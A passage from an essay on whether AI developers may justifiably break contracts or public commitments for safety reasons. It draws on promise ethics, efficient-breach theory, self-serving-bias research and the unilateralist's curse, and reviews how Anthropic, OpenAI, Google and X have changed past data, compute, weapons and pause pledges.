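For this reason a threshold deontologist should also require that the harm be likely and that the breach have a good chance of preventing it. The examples that make thresholds plausible have both features. Ross's friend, for instance, misses his meeting to prevent an accident he can see coming. Intuitions about that case don't show that he may break promises all year if each breach slightly lowers the number of accidents in the city. The cut-offs for these probabilities will be as blurred as the threshold for harm, but a one-in-a-million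 reduction in a speculative danger fails any reasonable one.

The developer could reply that safety work nearly always consists of small reductions in risk. An airline inspects thousands of parts, although each inspection hardly changes the chance of a crash. The combined effect is a good reason for the airline to pay for inspections, but it doesn't entitle the airline to take the money from a passenger's account. Likewise, an AI developer can pursue small reductions in risk at its own expense or by agreement with its customers.

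### Breaking a contract and paying for it

Some lawyers and economists would let the developer break the contract if it gains by doing so. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it", and nothing more. The theory of efficient breach holds that a party may break a contract and pay damages when this increases total value. It is most associated with Richard Posner, a judge who helped found the economic analysis of law.

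Suppose a developer agrees to reserve computing capacity for the bank next month for $100,000, payable on delivery. The capacity is worth $130,000 to the bank, which therefore expects to gain $30,000. A drug company then offers $180,000 for the same capacity, which is worth $200,000 to it. If the developer breaches, it owes the bank expectation damages, which is enough money to leave the bank as well off as if the developer had performed. The results below ignore the developer's costs, which are the same either way.

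| | Developer performs | Developer breaches and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's gain | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Developer's receipts | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Drug company's gain | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $130,000 | $200,000 |

The breach creates $70,000 of value and apparently costs the bank nothing. But as Shiffrin explains in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, US courts usually don't compensate some of the bank's real losses. The bank normally has to pay its own lawyers. It cannot recover losses that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when they signed, even if they were obvious by the time of the breach. It also has to look for a substitute, and gets nothing for losses it could have avoided by doing so. If these uncompensated losses came to $75,000, the breach would destroy $5,000 of value overall, but the developer would still be $50,000 better off.

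Shiffrin argues that morality requires people to do what they promised, and that they normally can't pay instead unless the other side consents. US contract law calls a contract an enforceable promise, yet it usually orders payment instead of performance and does not punish a deliberate breach. Her main objection is that this treats a wrong as something people may do for a price, and it would hold even if damages covered the other side's entire loss.

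Shiffrin distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the stronger version, breach is morally fine; the law professor David Slawson wrote that people have "done nothing wrong if they pay full compensation". Shiffrin answers that nobody can believe both that a promise still binds when a better opportunity comes along and that the opportunity justifies breaking it. In the weaker version, breach may be wrong, but contract law should encourage it for the sake of the economy. She argues that a decent person could not accept that as a reason for a law, because the community would be encouraging what its members agree is wrong.

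A defender of Holmes can reply that businesses know the law when they sign, so they are really promising to perform or pay. Shiffrin thinks that someone who says "I promise, unless something better comes along" has not made a promise. She also thinks that awarding damages departs from the morality of promising. Fried disagrees with her about damages in *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*. He had argued in his book that someone who breaks a promise can fairly be made to hand over its equivalent. Another paper in *Symposium—Contract as Promise at 30* also calls the moral criticism of efficient breach misplaced.

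The defenders have a fair point about the computing capacity. Both companies care about money, each could have negotiated for more protection, and the bank may not mind which of two equal sums it receives. Still, the law does not pressure the developer to breach. Shiffrin notes that directors who prefer to keep the company's word could probably argue that doing so serves its long-term interests, or that a deliberate breach would conflict with its mission statement. A safety mission can therefore give directors a reason to honour a contract as well as an excuse to break it. Shiffrin also cites a 1938 British ruling that an executor never has a duty to break an enforceable contract, because breach is unlawful.

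### Why confidentiality is different

Efficient breach works best when money can replace what the other side lost. A bank that loses computing capacity can buy more elsewhere, but it cannot buy back the confidentiality of prompts that a stranger has read. The developer can delete a stored file, but it cannot make a reviewer forget it or recover stolen copies. US law partly accounts for this problem, since courts are more willing to order performance when damages would not adequately protect the other side. An order to stop storing prompts helps the bank much more if it comes before anyone has read them.

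The loss is also hard to price. Suppose the stored prompts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking and a leak would cost the bank $50 million, so the expected loss is $50,000. If the bank sues before any leak, it may struggle to prove a loss. If the prompts leak, a contract that caps damages at a year's fees may cover only a small part of the $50 million. Either way, the developer doesn't pay a sum that reflects the risk it took with the bank's data. If the developer breached the contract secretly, the bank may never find out that it has a claim, and the developer pays nothing.

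When a developer breaks its contract with a bank by storing the bank's prompts, the bank's depositors can be harmed too. The prompts may contain a depositor's debts, divorce or medical bills, but the depositor never agreed to the storage and gets none of the damages. Efficient breach leaves out this harm because it assumes that only the contract's two parties bear the losses, so that paying one of them is enough compensation. Even if the bank would happily accept $50,000 to let the developer store the prompts, it may have promised its depositors not to make that deal.

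A safety-minded developer might answer that it breaks the contract to protect the public, including depositors, rather than to sell anything. This is a better motive than profit, but it makes the case less like efficient breach. A court can check the drug company's $180,000 offer, whereas the safety gain exists only as the developer's estimate, so nobody can tell whether the breach increased total value. Courts can sometimes make a party surrender the profit from a deliberate breach, but that remedy doesn't deter a developer that expects no profit.

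### What contract law excuses

Contract law releases people from their agreements in some circumstances. If a fire destroys the only data centre that could do the promised work, performance is impossible and the developer is usually not liable. Modern US law also excuses performance that an unexpected event has made impracticable, meaning extremely difficult or costly. The party must not have caused the event or accepted its risk. A related excuse, frustration of purpose, applies when an unexpected event destroys the whole point of a contract, as when someone rents a balcony to watch a parade and the city cancels it.

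None of this helps the developer that wants the bank's prompts. It can keep its promise by not storing them, which is as easy after the security team's warning as before. Every large AI developer knew about misuse when it signed its contracts, so misuse was not an unexpected event. It would not help the developer to claim that both sides mistakenly believed its filters could catch attackers without stored text. The law places the burden of surprises on the party that reasonably bears the risk, as Shiffrin notes, and the developer knows far more about its filters than the bank does.

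Illegality is a stronger excuse, and it applies to a withdrawal like that of Fable 5 in June. It would normally also excuse a company that broke a promise to delete data because a court ordered it to keep the data. Courts also refuse to enforce terms that violate public policy, such as a clause that forbids an employee from reporting a crime to the police. A developer could argue that zero retention violates public policy by protecting attackers. A judge would probably reject that argument, because promising not to keep a customer's confidential text is ordinary and lawful. European data-protection law even requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

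Each of these excuses depends on something a court can examine, such as a burnt building, a statute or the wording of a clause. A party's belief that a breach would serve the greater good is not one of them. If it were, a sincere but mistaken belief would excuse a breach just as a correct one would, and the bank would bear the losses from the developer's errors. A further symposium paper points out that contract law also generally makes liability strict. The bank has to show that the developer failed to do what it promised, and the developer's good intentions are no defence.

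The law could have a different list of excuses and still be consistent with the philosophy of promising. Richard Craswell argued in *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising* (1989) that ideals such as fidelity cannot determine contract law's background rules, which apply when the parties have not written their own. A legislature could add an excuse for breaches that prevent catastrophes. Unless one does, a developer that wants such an excuse needs the bank's agreement. Without the excuse, a developer that stopped a massacre by breaking its contract would still owe the bank damages, much as Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should make amends.

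## Why a developer's own judgement of the stakes is suspect

Under both consequentialism and threshold deontology, the argument for breaking a promise depends on the size of the danger, and in the bank's case the developer itself estimates that danger. Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, gave a reason to distrust such estimates in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in June 2026, just after the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline. He thinks Anthropic believes what it says about safety, and this worries him more than lying would.

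Thompson starts from what an AI company needs to make money. Cheaper rivals copy its models, so it needs to deal with users directly instead of supplying other software companies. It also needs records of real work, which he considers the most powerful way to improve a model, and would rather not help competitors catch up. Anthropic cited safety for both its 30-day retention rule, which gave it customers' data, and the hidden limits in Fable 5, which made the model less helpful to rivals. Thompson calls the repeated match between safety and profit "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He expects Anthropic to restrict other companies' access to its models too, and to give the same reason.

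The blogger Manton Reece quotes an earlier update in which Thompson said that a business analyst would see the hidden limits as a hard-nosed decision to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters would see them as a regrettable safety decision that keeps the technology in responsible hands.

When a developer sincerely believes its safety reasons, its employees are less likely to challenge its decisions. If a company knows those reasons are excuses, some employees will feel uneasy, and they may object, resign or talk to a journalist. Thompson says that OpenAI was in conflict with itself for years after it released ChatGPT, because a research laboratory had suddenly become a consumer business. He sees Anthropic's staff, mission and business as aligned, so a profitable decision made for safety reasons meets little resistance inside the company.

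Thompson goes too far when he concludes from the hidden limits and the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic's leaders want "power over everything and everyone". A company can think its rivals are careless without wanting that. He also treats the Pentagon dispute as a bid for control, but Anthropic's refusal put a large contract at risk. A company that always found safety reasons for doing what paid best would probably have signed.

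### Thompson's prediction about training

Thompson also made a prediction that outsiders can partly check. He suspected that Anthropic would eventually use the data it retained under the June rule if it did not lose a significant number of customers over the rule. Anthropic had promised not to train on that data, but it had not backed the promise with a guarantee, such as storing the data with a third party. Thompson could imagine the company giving safety as its reason, since a model trained on real attacks might resist them better.

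On 1 September Anthropic replied to this kind of suspicion, though not to Thompson by name. It said that the rule was not motivated by a wish to train on enterprise data, and that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will." An auditor with access to the training records could check the claim about past training, but customers cannot. The pledge about future training adds to the no-training clause in Anthropic's commercial terms, because changing that clause would now also mean breaking a public promise. However, the pledge does not make clear whether a customer who clicks to accept new terms has given "explicit permission".

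In the same announcement, Anthropic softened the retention rule. Thompson and Sharp, in their weekly newsletter, attribute this to money and strong competition from OpenAI. The change leaves Thompson's prediction untested, because it assumed customers would tolerate the rule, and many did not. Customers who now store the text themselves have the kind of safeguard he said was missing, but those who don't qualify to do so still depend on Anthropic's promise.

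The episode counts partly against Thompson's wider argument, because the rule hurt Anthropic's sales. But it also supports him. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests," yet within three weeks it had waived the rule for eligible customers. Customers and a competitor forced the correction, and a small company that dislikes a developer's judgement has much less power to do so. Commercial pressure on Anthropic has probably grown since then, because in November it held the largest initial public offering in history, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

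### What a match between motive and profit proves

A claim can be both profitable and true. A drug company makes money by saying that its drug works, and often the drug does work. Regulators require a trial because the company would probably say the drug works even if it didn't.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer announces a safety measure, and a customer would otherwise think it 50% likely that the measure is necessary. If the measure is profitable, the developer might adopt it 90% of the time when it is necessary and 60% of the time when it isn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds that it is necessary by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which should raise the customer's estimate to 60%. If the measure loses money, the developer might adopt it 70% of the time when it is necessary and only 10% of the time when it isn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds by 7, which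 should raise the estimate to about 88%.

So the profit makes the developer's word weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the measure is useless. The customer's probability went up in both cases. A critic needs evidence about attacks, not just about the developer's motive, to show that attacks across many requests are rare or that filters on single requests would catch them.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's costly decisions, such as the retention rule, should be stronger evidence of its sincerity than its profitable ones. But a sincere developer can still be wrong, and its errors may tend to favour its own interests.

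### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Psychologists call this leaning self-serving bias, the tendency to judge something as right or true because it benefits oneself. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one of the clearest tests of it, in which 98 business students argued over a lawsuit in pairs. One student in each pair played a plaintiff who wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same evidence, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

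The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The students' roles had changed how they read the evidence. Secret knowledge and bluffing can't explain the gap, because both sides had the same information and a reason to guess accurately.

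In the other 23 pairs, the researchers asked each student to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap fell to $4,676, small enough to be chance, and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had changed nothing. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a developer that admits in an essay that its mission might cloud its judgement probably hasn't made that judgement any clearer. Having the security team write out the case against storing the bank's prompts is more promising.

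Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to how selectively people weigh information (*Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, 1997). A related experiment from 1995 showed that people who know which side they are on are more likely to reach a deadlock. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

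A security team that has studied attacks for years differs greatly from students who argue over an imaginary accident for half an hour, and its experience might help. But Babcock and Loewenstein also found biased judgements of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Babcock and colleagues explain that practice may not cure the bias, because a negotiator would have to lose in court many times before blaming her own judgement instead of the judges'. A developer has even less chance to learn from its mistakes, because nobody ever rules on whether an attack on the bank would have happened.

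Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), an influential review, explains how people can be biased and sincere at once. Kunda argued that people try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But wanting the conclusion affects which memories they search and how strictly they test each piece of evidence. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while men's coffee drinking made no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

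If Kunda is right, bias affects judgement most where the evidence is vague. An engineer who wants the bank's prompts can't easily convince herself that a filter caught an attack when the log has no record of it. She can much more easily estimate the reduction in risk at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, and in the earlier expected-value example that difference decided whether to break the promise.

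The arguments people have made may also bias their later judgements. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by explaining how she can help the client succeed. When she later reports on whether the client will survive, those reasons come to mind more easily. Staff at an AI developer may spend months telling governments and recruits that misuse is a grave danger and that their company handles it best, and then have to judge one ambiguous warning about a bank. The article infers this effect from experiments on memory, so the evidence is less direct than that from the lawsuit experiments.

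### Weaker evidence for moral licensing

Critics of mission-driven companies sometimes suggest that people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad afterwards. Psychologists call this moral licensing. On this theory, a developer that had turned down a military contract on principle might feel freer to break a promise to a bank.

In a well-known early experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) found that people given the chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a job. Many similar studies followed, but later reviews have made the effect look much smaller. The first meta-analysis, which combined many experiments, put it at 0.31 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. However, journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. *Licensing via Credentials*, a report on a replication of the 2001 study,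 describes two attempts to correct for this, which gave estimates of 0.18 and −0.05. The second had a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.16, so the true effect could well be zero.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They combined 115 experiments, totalling 21,770 participants, and compared those in which participants were observed with those in which they were not. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 with observation and −0.01 without it. They suggest that people who have shown others their good character can behave a little less well without losing their reputation. Several large replications may have found no effect because psychologists have moved many experiments online, where nobody is watching.

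If this is right, a developer's public record matters more than its private sense of virtue, because the record might lead it to expect forgiveness. But the comparison is between different studies, which may differ in other ways. The experiments also mostly concern small acts by individuals, so they are poor evidence about whether a company will break a contract. The case against trusting a developer's own judgement is stronger if it relies on the lawsuit experiments and leaves out moral licensing.

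### The unilateralist's curse

Developers could cause harm even if none of them were biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member wants only the common good and any member can act alone. Each estimates the value of an act, with some random error. A harmful act goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value badly enough, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value at an auction wins and overpays.

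If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the probability *P* that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose ten AI developers each consider breaking a commitment on safety grounds, and the breach would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one commits the breach is about 65%. With two developers it would be 19%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

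The unilateralist's curse applies only when each member of a group can cause the same harm. It doesn't apply to the decision to store the bank's prompts, because only one developer holds them. But if even one leading developer misjudged the stakes and broke its commitments, that could damage customers' trust in all of them.

The 65% figure also assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which isn't realistic. Leading AI companies hire from the same places, read the same research and watch one another. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance of any breach would fall to 10%, because all ten would be right or wrong together. But on average one developer in ten would still misjudge the case, and a customer who wanted to leave after a breach would find that the other nine had made the same mistake.

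Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormously powerful bomb. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building such a bomb, confided in colleagues and so helped to start Britain's bomb project. His motives were good and the danger was real enough to take seriously, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

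One remedy is for each actor to demand more evidence before acting alone. In one of the paper's models, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever she estimates that the act has positive value. If three others could also act, she should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero. She should value the act as if she were the most optimistic of the four, because her decision changes the outcome only if she is. If a developer alone thinks a breach is justified, while rivals with similar information keep their promises, it should treat their restraint as evidence against its own estimate.

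Another remedy is to let a majority decide, or to follow existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone. A vote among developers would leave out the banks and depositors who bear the harm, and the paper notes that there may be moral grounds for giving everyone affected a vote. Contracts already do something similar. The bank's agreement requires the developer to get the bank's consent before it stores anything, so under the agreement, data would be wrongly stored only if a second party with different interests made the same mistake as the developer.

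Too much deference can also cause harm. Suppose that storing some data is necessary to prevent a disaster, that ten parties have to approve it, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. The paper treats this as the same problem in reverse, and gives vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. It also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. If everyone with unwelcome information waits for the others to agree before revealing it, they may all stay silent.

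The curse is therefore a reason for a developer to raise its standard of proof, but not to ignore a danger that only it can see. If the developer has evidence that its rivals lack, their inaction is only a weak sign that the danger isn't real. It can still show the evidence to somebody who doesn't share its interests, such as the bank's security chief.

### Warnings from within the safety movement

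Some of the clearest warnings against breaking rules for the greater good come from people who take AI catastrophe very seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution shaped them to seek power while sincerely believing that they seek it for everyone's good. A revolutionary may honestly think that he would rule better than the old elite, and then behave much as it did.

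Yudkowsky concluded that people should follow a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of their tribe, even when cheating would benefit the tribe. He justified the rule by its results, since people who make exceptions whenever one seems right will make too many bad ones. Philosophers often ask whether it would be right to kill one innocent person to save five, stipulating that nothing else would work and that the killer knows this for certain. Yudkowsky replied that a human being can't have that certainty, though he allowed that a mind built differently might.

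Yudkowsky's account of human evolution is partly speculative, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The lawsuit experiments show the same weakness on a small scale. However, if storing the prompts were the only way to stop a massacre, a developer that strictly followed Yudkowsky's rule would keep its promise and let the massacre happen. He would presumably answer that developers will think they are in that position far more often than they are.

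Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a different test in *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016). He picks the option with the best consequences, but when he imagines choosing an option, he pretends that the choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would make it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he counts the harm that would result if the other person had known all along that he would break it in these circumstances.

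In an ordinary calculation, the developer expects storing the bank's prompts to do less damage if it keeps the storage secret. Under Christiano's test, secrecy doesn't help, because the developer has to suppose that the bank knew before signing that its prompts would be stored. The bank would then have sent its prompts elsewhere, and the developer would have had nothing to store. The same test would permit a breach in an emergency so plain that the bank, if asked beforehand, would have accepted the exception.

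Christiano's test still leaves the developer to estimate the benefit of a breach. If the developer persuades itself that humanity's survival is at stake, it can decide that the benefit outweighs even universal distrust. So although the test guards well against secrecy, it does little to stop a developer from exaggerating the stakes. Yudkowsky's rule guards against both, but it also forbids some breaches that would have been right.

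### FTX

Both essays had been public for years when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He said he was making money to give it away, and his foundation funded AI safety research, among other causes.

FTX's terms of service promised customers that their digital assets remained their own property and that FTX would not lend them out. But Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, took billions of dollars of customers' deposits. FTX's software let Alameda run up debts that would have made the exchange close any other customer's positions. The money went towards repaying Alameda's lenders, property in the Bahamas, political donations and investments, including about $500 million in Anthropic.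 When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them.

In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March, finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. The defence argued that customers would probably get their money back in the bankruptcy. Kaplan compared this to a thief asking for a lighter sentence because he had bet his loot in Las Vegas and won. FTX's administrators eventually sold the Anthropic shares for roughly $1.3 billion, well over twice what Alameda had paid, but the customers had never agreed to take that risk.

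It is harder to establish how far Bankman-Fried's moral beliefs caused the fraud. The best evidence that they did came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that view, because only maximising utility mattered. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account fits his earlier public statements. In interviews he gave before he had to defend himself, he said he would accept enormous gambles if the expected value was high enough.

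Other evidence suggests that the philosophy was partly for show. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in private messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He said it had, but that this was not all of it. Kaplan put more weight on Bankman-Fried's ambition for political influence, and said Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted only making a bad bet on the odds of getting caught. Financiers with no interest in moral philosophy have also used customers' money to cover trading losses. William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism and encouraged Bankman-Fried's plan to earn money for charity, responded that the movement's own books contained warnings against exactly this reasoning.

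The beliefs were probably a contributing cause. They don't explain the property in the Bahamas, but a man who thought that only expected results mattered had one less reason to stop when Alameda needed the money. The warnings that MacAskill cited evidently did not restrain him. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, since a person whose judgement leans towards what he wants will tend to decide that such warnings don't apply to him.

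An AI developer that stored a bank's prompts to trace an attack would be doing something much less serious than taking people's savings and spending some of them on himself, as Bankman-Fried did. But the bank's position would be much like that of FTX's customers, who had a written promise about property they had handed over, no way to see whether the company kept that promise, and a founder whose good intentions seemed a reason to trust him. Even after a month-long trial that included Bankman-Fried's private messages and his closest colleagues' testimony, people who have studied the case disagree about what he believed. A bank choosing a supplier knows far less about the people who run an AI company.

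## How far past commitments have constrained AI developers

Customers who cannot tell what a company's leaders believe can look at how the company has treated its earlier promises. AI developers have made commitments about users' data, limits on dangerous work, and funding for safety research, and have since changed or dropped several of them. Competitive pressure seems to explain more of these changes than any judgement that safety required them.

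### Promises about training on users' data

In June 2024 Anthropic stated that it did not train, and had not trained, its generative models on users' data without "explicit permission" (quoted in Willison 2024). It did not promise to continue this practice, but a user could reasonably have relied on the statement, especially as Anthropic presented privacy as one of its core principles.

By February 2025, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed training on a conversation if the user opted in, the user reported it to the company, or Anthropic's systems flagged it for safety review. Anthropic could use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, and it called this use "consistent with Anthropic's safety mission". Users could read this mission-based exception before they typed anything.

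Anthropic made a much larger change on 28 August 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that it would now train on conversations from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. A pop-up asked existing users to choose by 8 October, after which they could not use Claude until they did. If users allowed training, Anthropic would keep their conversations for five years instead of 30 days. The change applied only to new conversations and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic said the data would help it detect misuse and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

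Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now train on a user's conversations unless the user switched the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, but a person who clicks through a pop-up to get back to work has hardly given explicit permission as most readers would have understood it in 2024. Wheeler also notes that Anthropic's new policy cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI has a positive impact on society, so the company was using its mission as part of its legal case for processing personal data.

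Anthropic announced the change, emailed users about it and did not apply it to old conversations unless users resumed them, so it was a change of terms rather than a breach. The new terms excluded business customers, including those who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The change would therefore not have affected the bank in the earlier example, though a bank clerk who used Claude at home would have had to make a decision.

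X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, handled a similar change less openly. In July 2024 its users discovered a setting, on by default, that allowed their posts and their conversations with the chatbot Grok to be used to train it. X's privacy policy had mentioned AI training since September 2023, but few people knew about the setting until other users posted warnings. X agreed to stop using European users' public posts from a three-month period to train Grok because Ireland's data-protection regulator could enforce the law on their behalf and took X to court.

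Developers have also strengthened data promises. In March 2023 OpenAI, which had trained on API customers' data by default, began requiring them to opt in. That change protected businesses, and when Anthropic reduced some protections for consumers in 2025, it kept them for businesses. Businesses probably fared better because large customers can take their money elsewhere and have lawyers who read the terms.

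### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which AI researchers need for experiments and which a company could otherwise use for its products.

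OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, after both of its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board tried and failed to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, although another said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%.

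It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The promise then covered 20 units over four years, or 5 units a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's total capacity had since grown to 300 units, those 5 units would be only 1.7% of it. A share of 1% to 2% could therefore fall far short of the promise if measured against the July 2023 compute, or almost meet it if measured against the later total. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. It had dedicated the compute to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work by other teams might count too.

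Still, a company that intended to keep the promise would probably not have refused its main safety team's requests and then closed the team. It would also have had good reason to publish the figures, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It also did not announce that it was dropping the promise or give a reason. The closest it came to explaining was after Leike resigned, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would focus on rigorous testing of the models it was developing.

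Critics fear that safety-minded companies will break their promises for the sake of their mission, but if Leike was right, OpenAI broke a promise about safety to prioritize its products.

### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It made this pledge after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

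Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post the same day. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together to support national security. They did not say explicitly that Google had dropped the weapons pledge, and most people learned of it from journalists. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

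Hassabis and Manyika cited competition between countries, a reason that readers can assess. OpenAI never gave such a reason for its compute promise. But that competition was already obvious in 2018, and an absolute refusal to build weapons is useful mainly when weapons contracts would pay well. The new wording lets Google judge each project, so an employee who joined because of the old pledge can no longer point to a sentence that a weapons contract would violate.

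### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company had to have in place for each level of dangerous capability. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready.

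On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained that promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that safeguards Anthropic had promised to adopt alone, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to keep its existing protections. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that it also promises to delay dangerous work, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" over its competitors.

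Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies remained ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before the studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for instance, thinks that the highest level of security for AI models is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

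Anthropic also argued that stopping while others continued would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company argued that if it paused, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence others.

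The existence of reckless competitors is not enough to support this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, its one point is removed. The pause fails to reduce the total risk only if it leads the other four to add at least one more point between them, perhaps because they lose a good example or the results of the first developer's research. That could happen, but nobody has measured it. The estimate comes from the company that would lose most by pausing, so it deserves the same suspicion as any developer's judgement of its own stakes.

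Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, gave a different answer in Axios. He said that AI companies had themselves to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling regulation. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, every company would have had to pause under the same conditions. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules. They add that a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger because of the sacrifice involved, and might have pushed governments to act. It would not have the same effect if a company reported that a model was too risky but released it anyway.

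They nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The old policy had also given the company a reason to deny that its models had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Whether the old promise was ever firm

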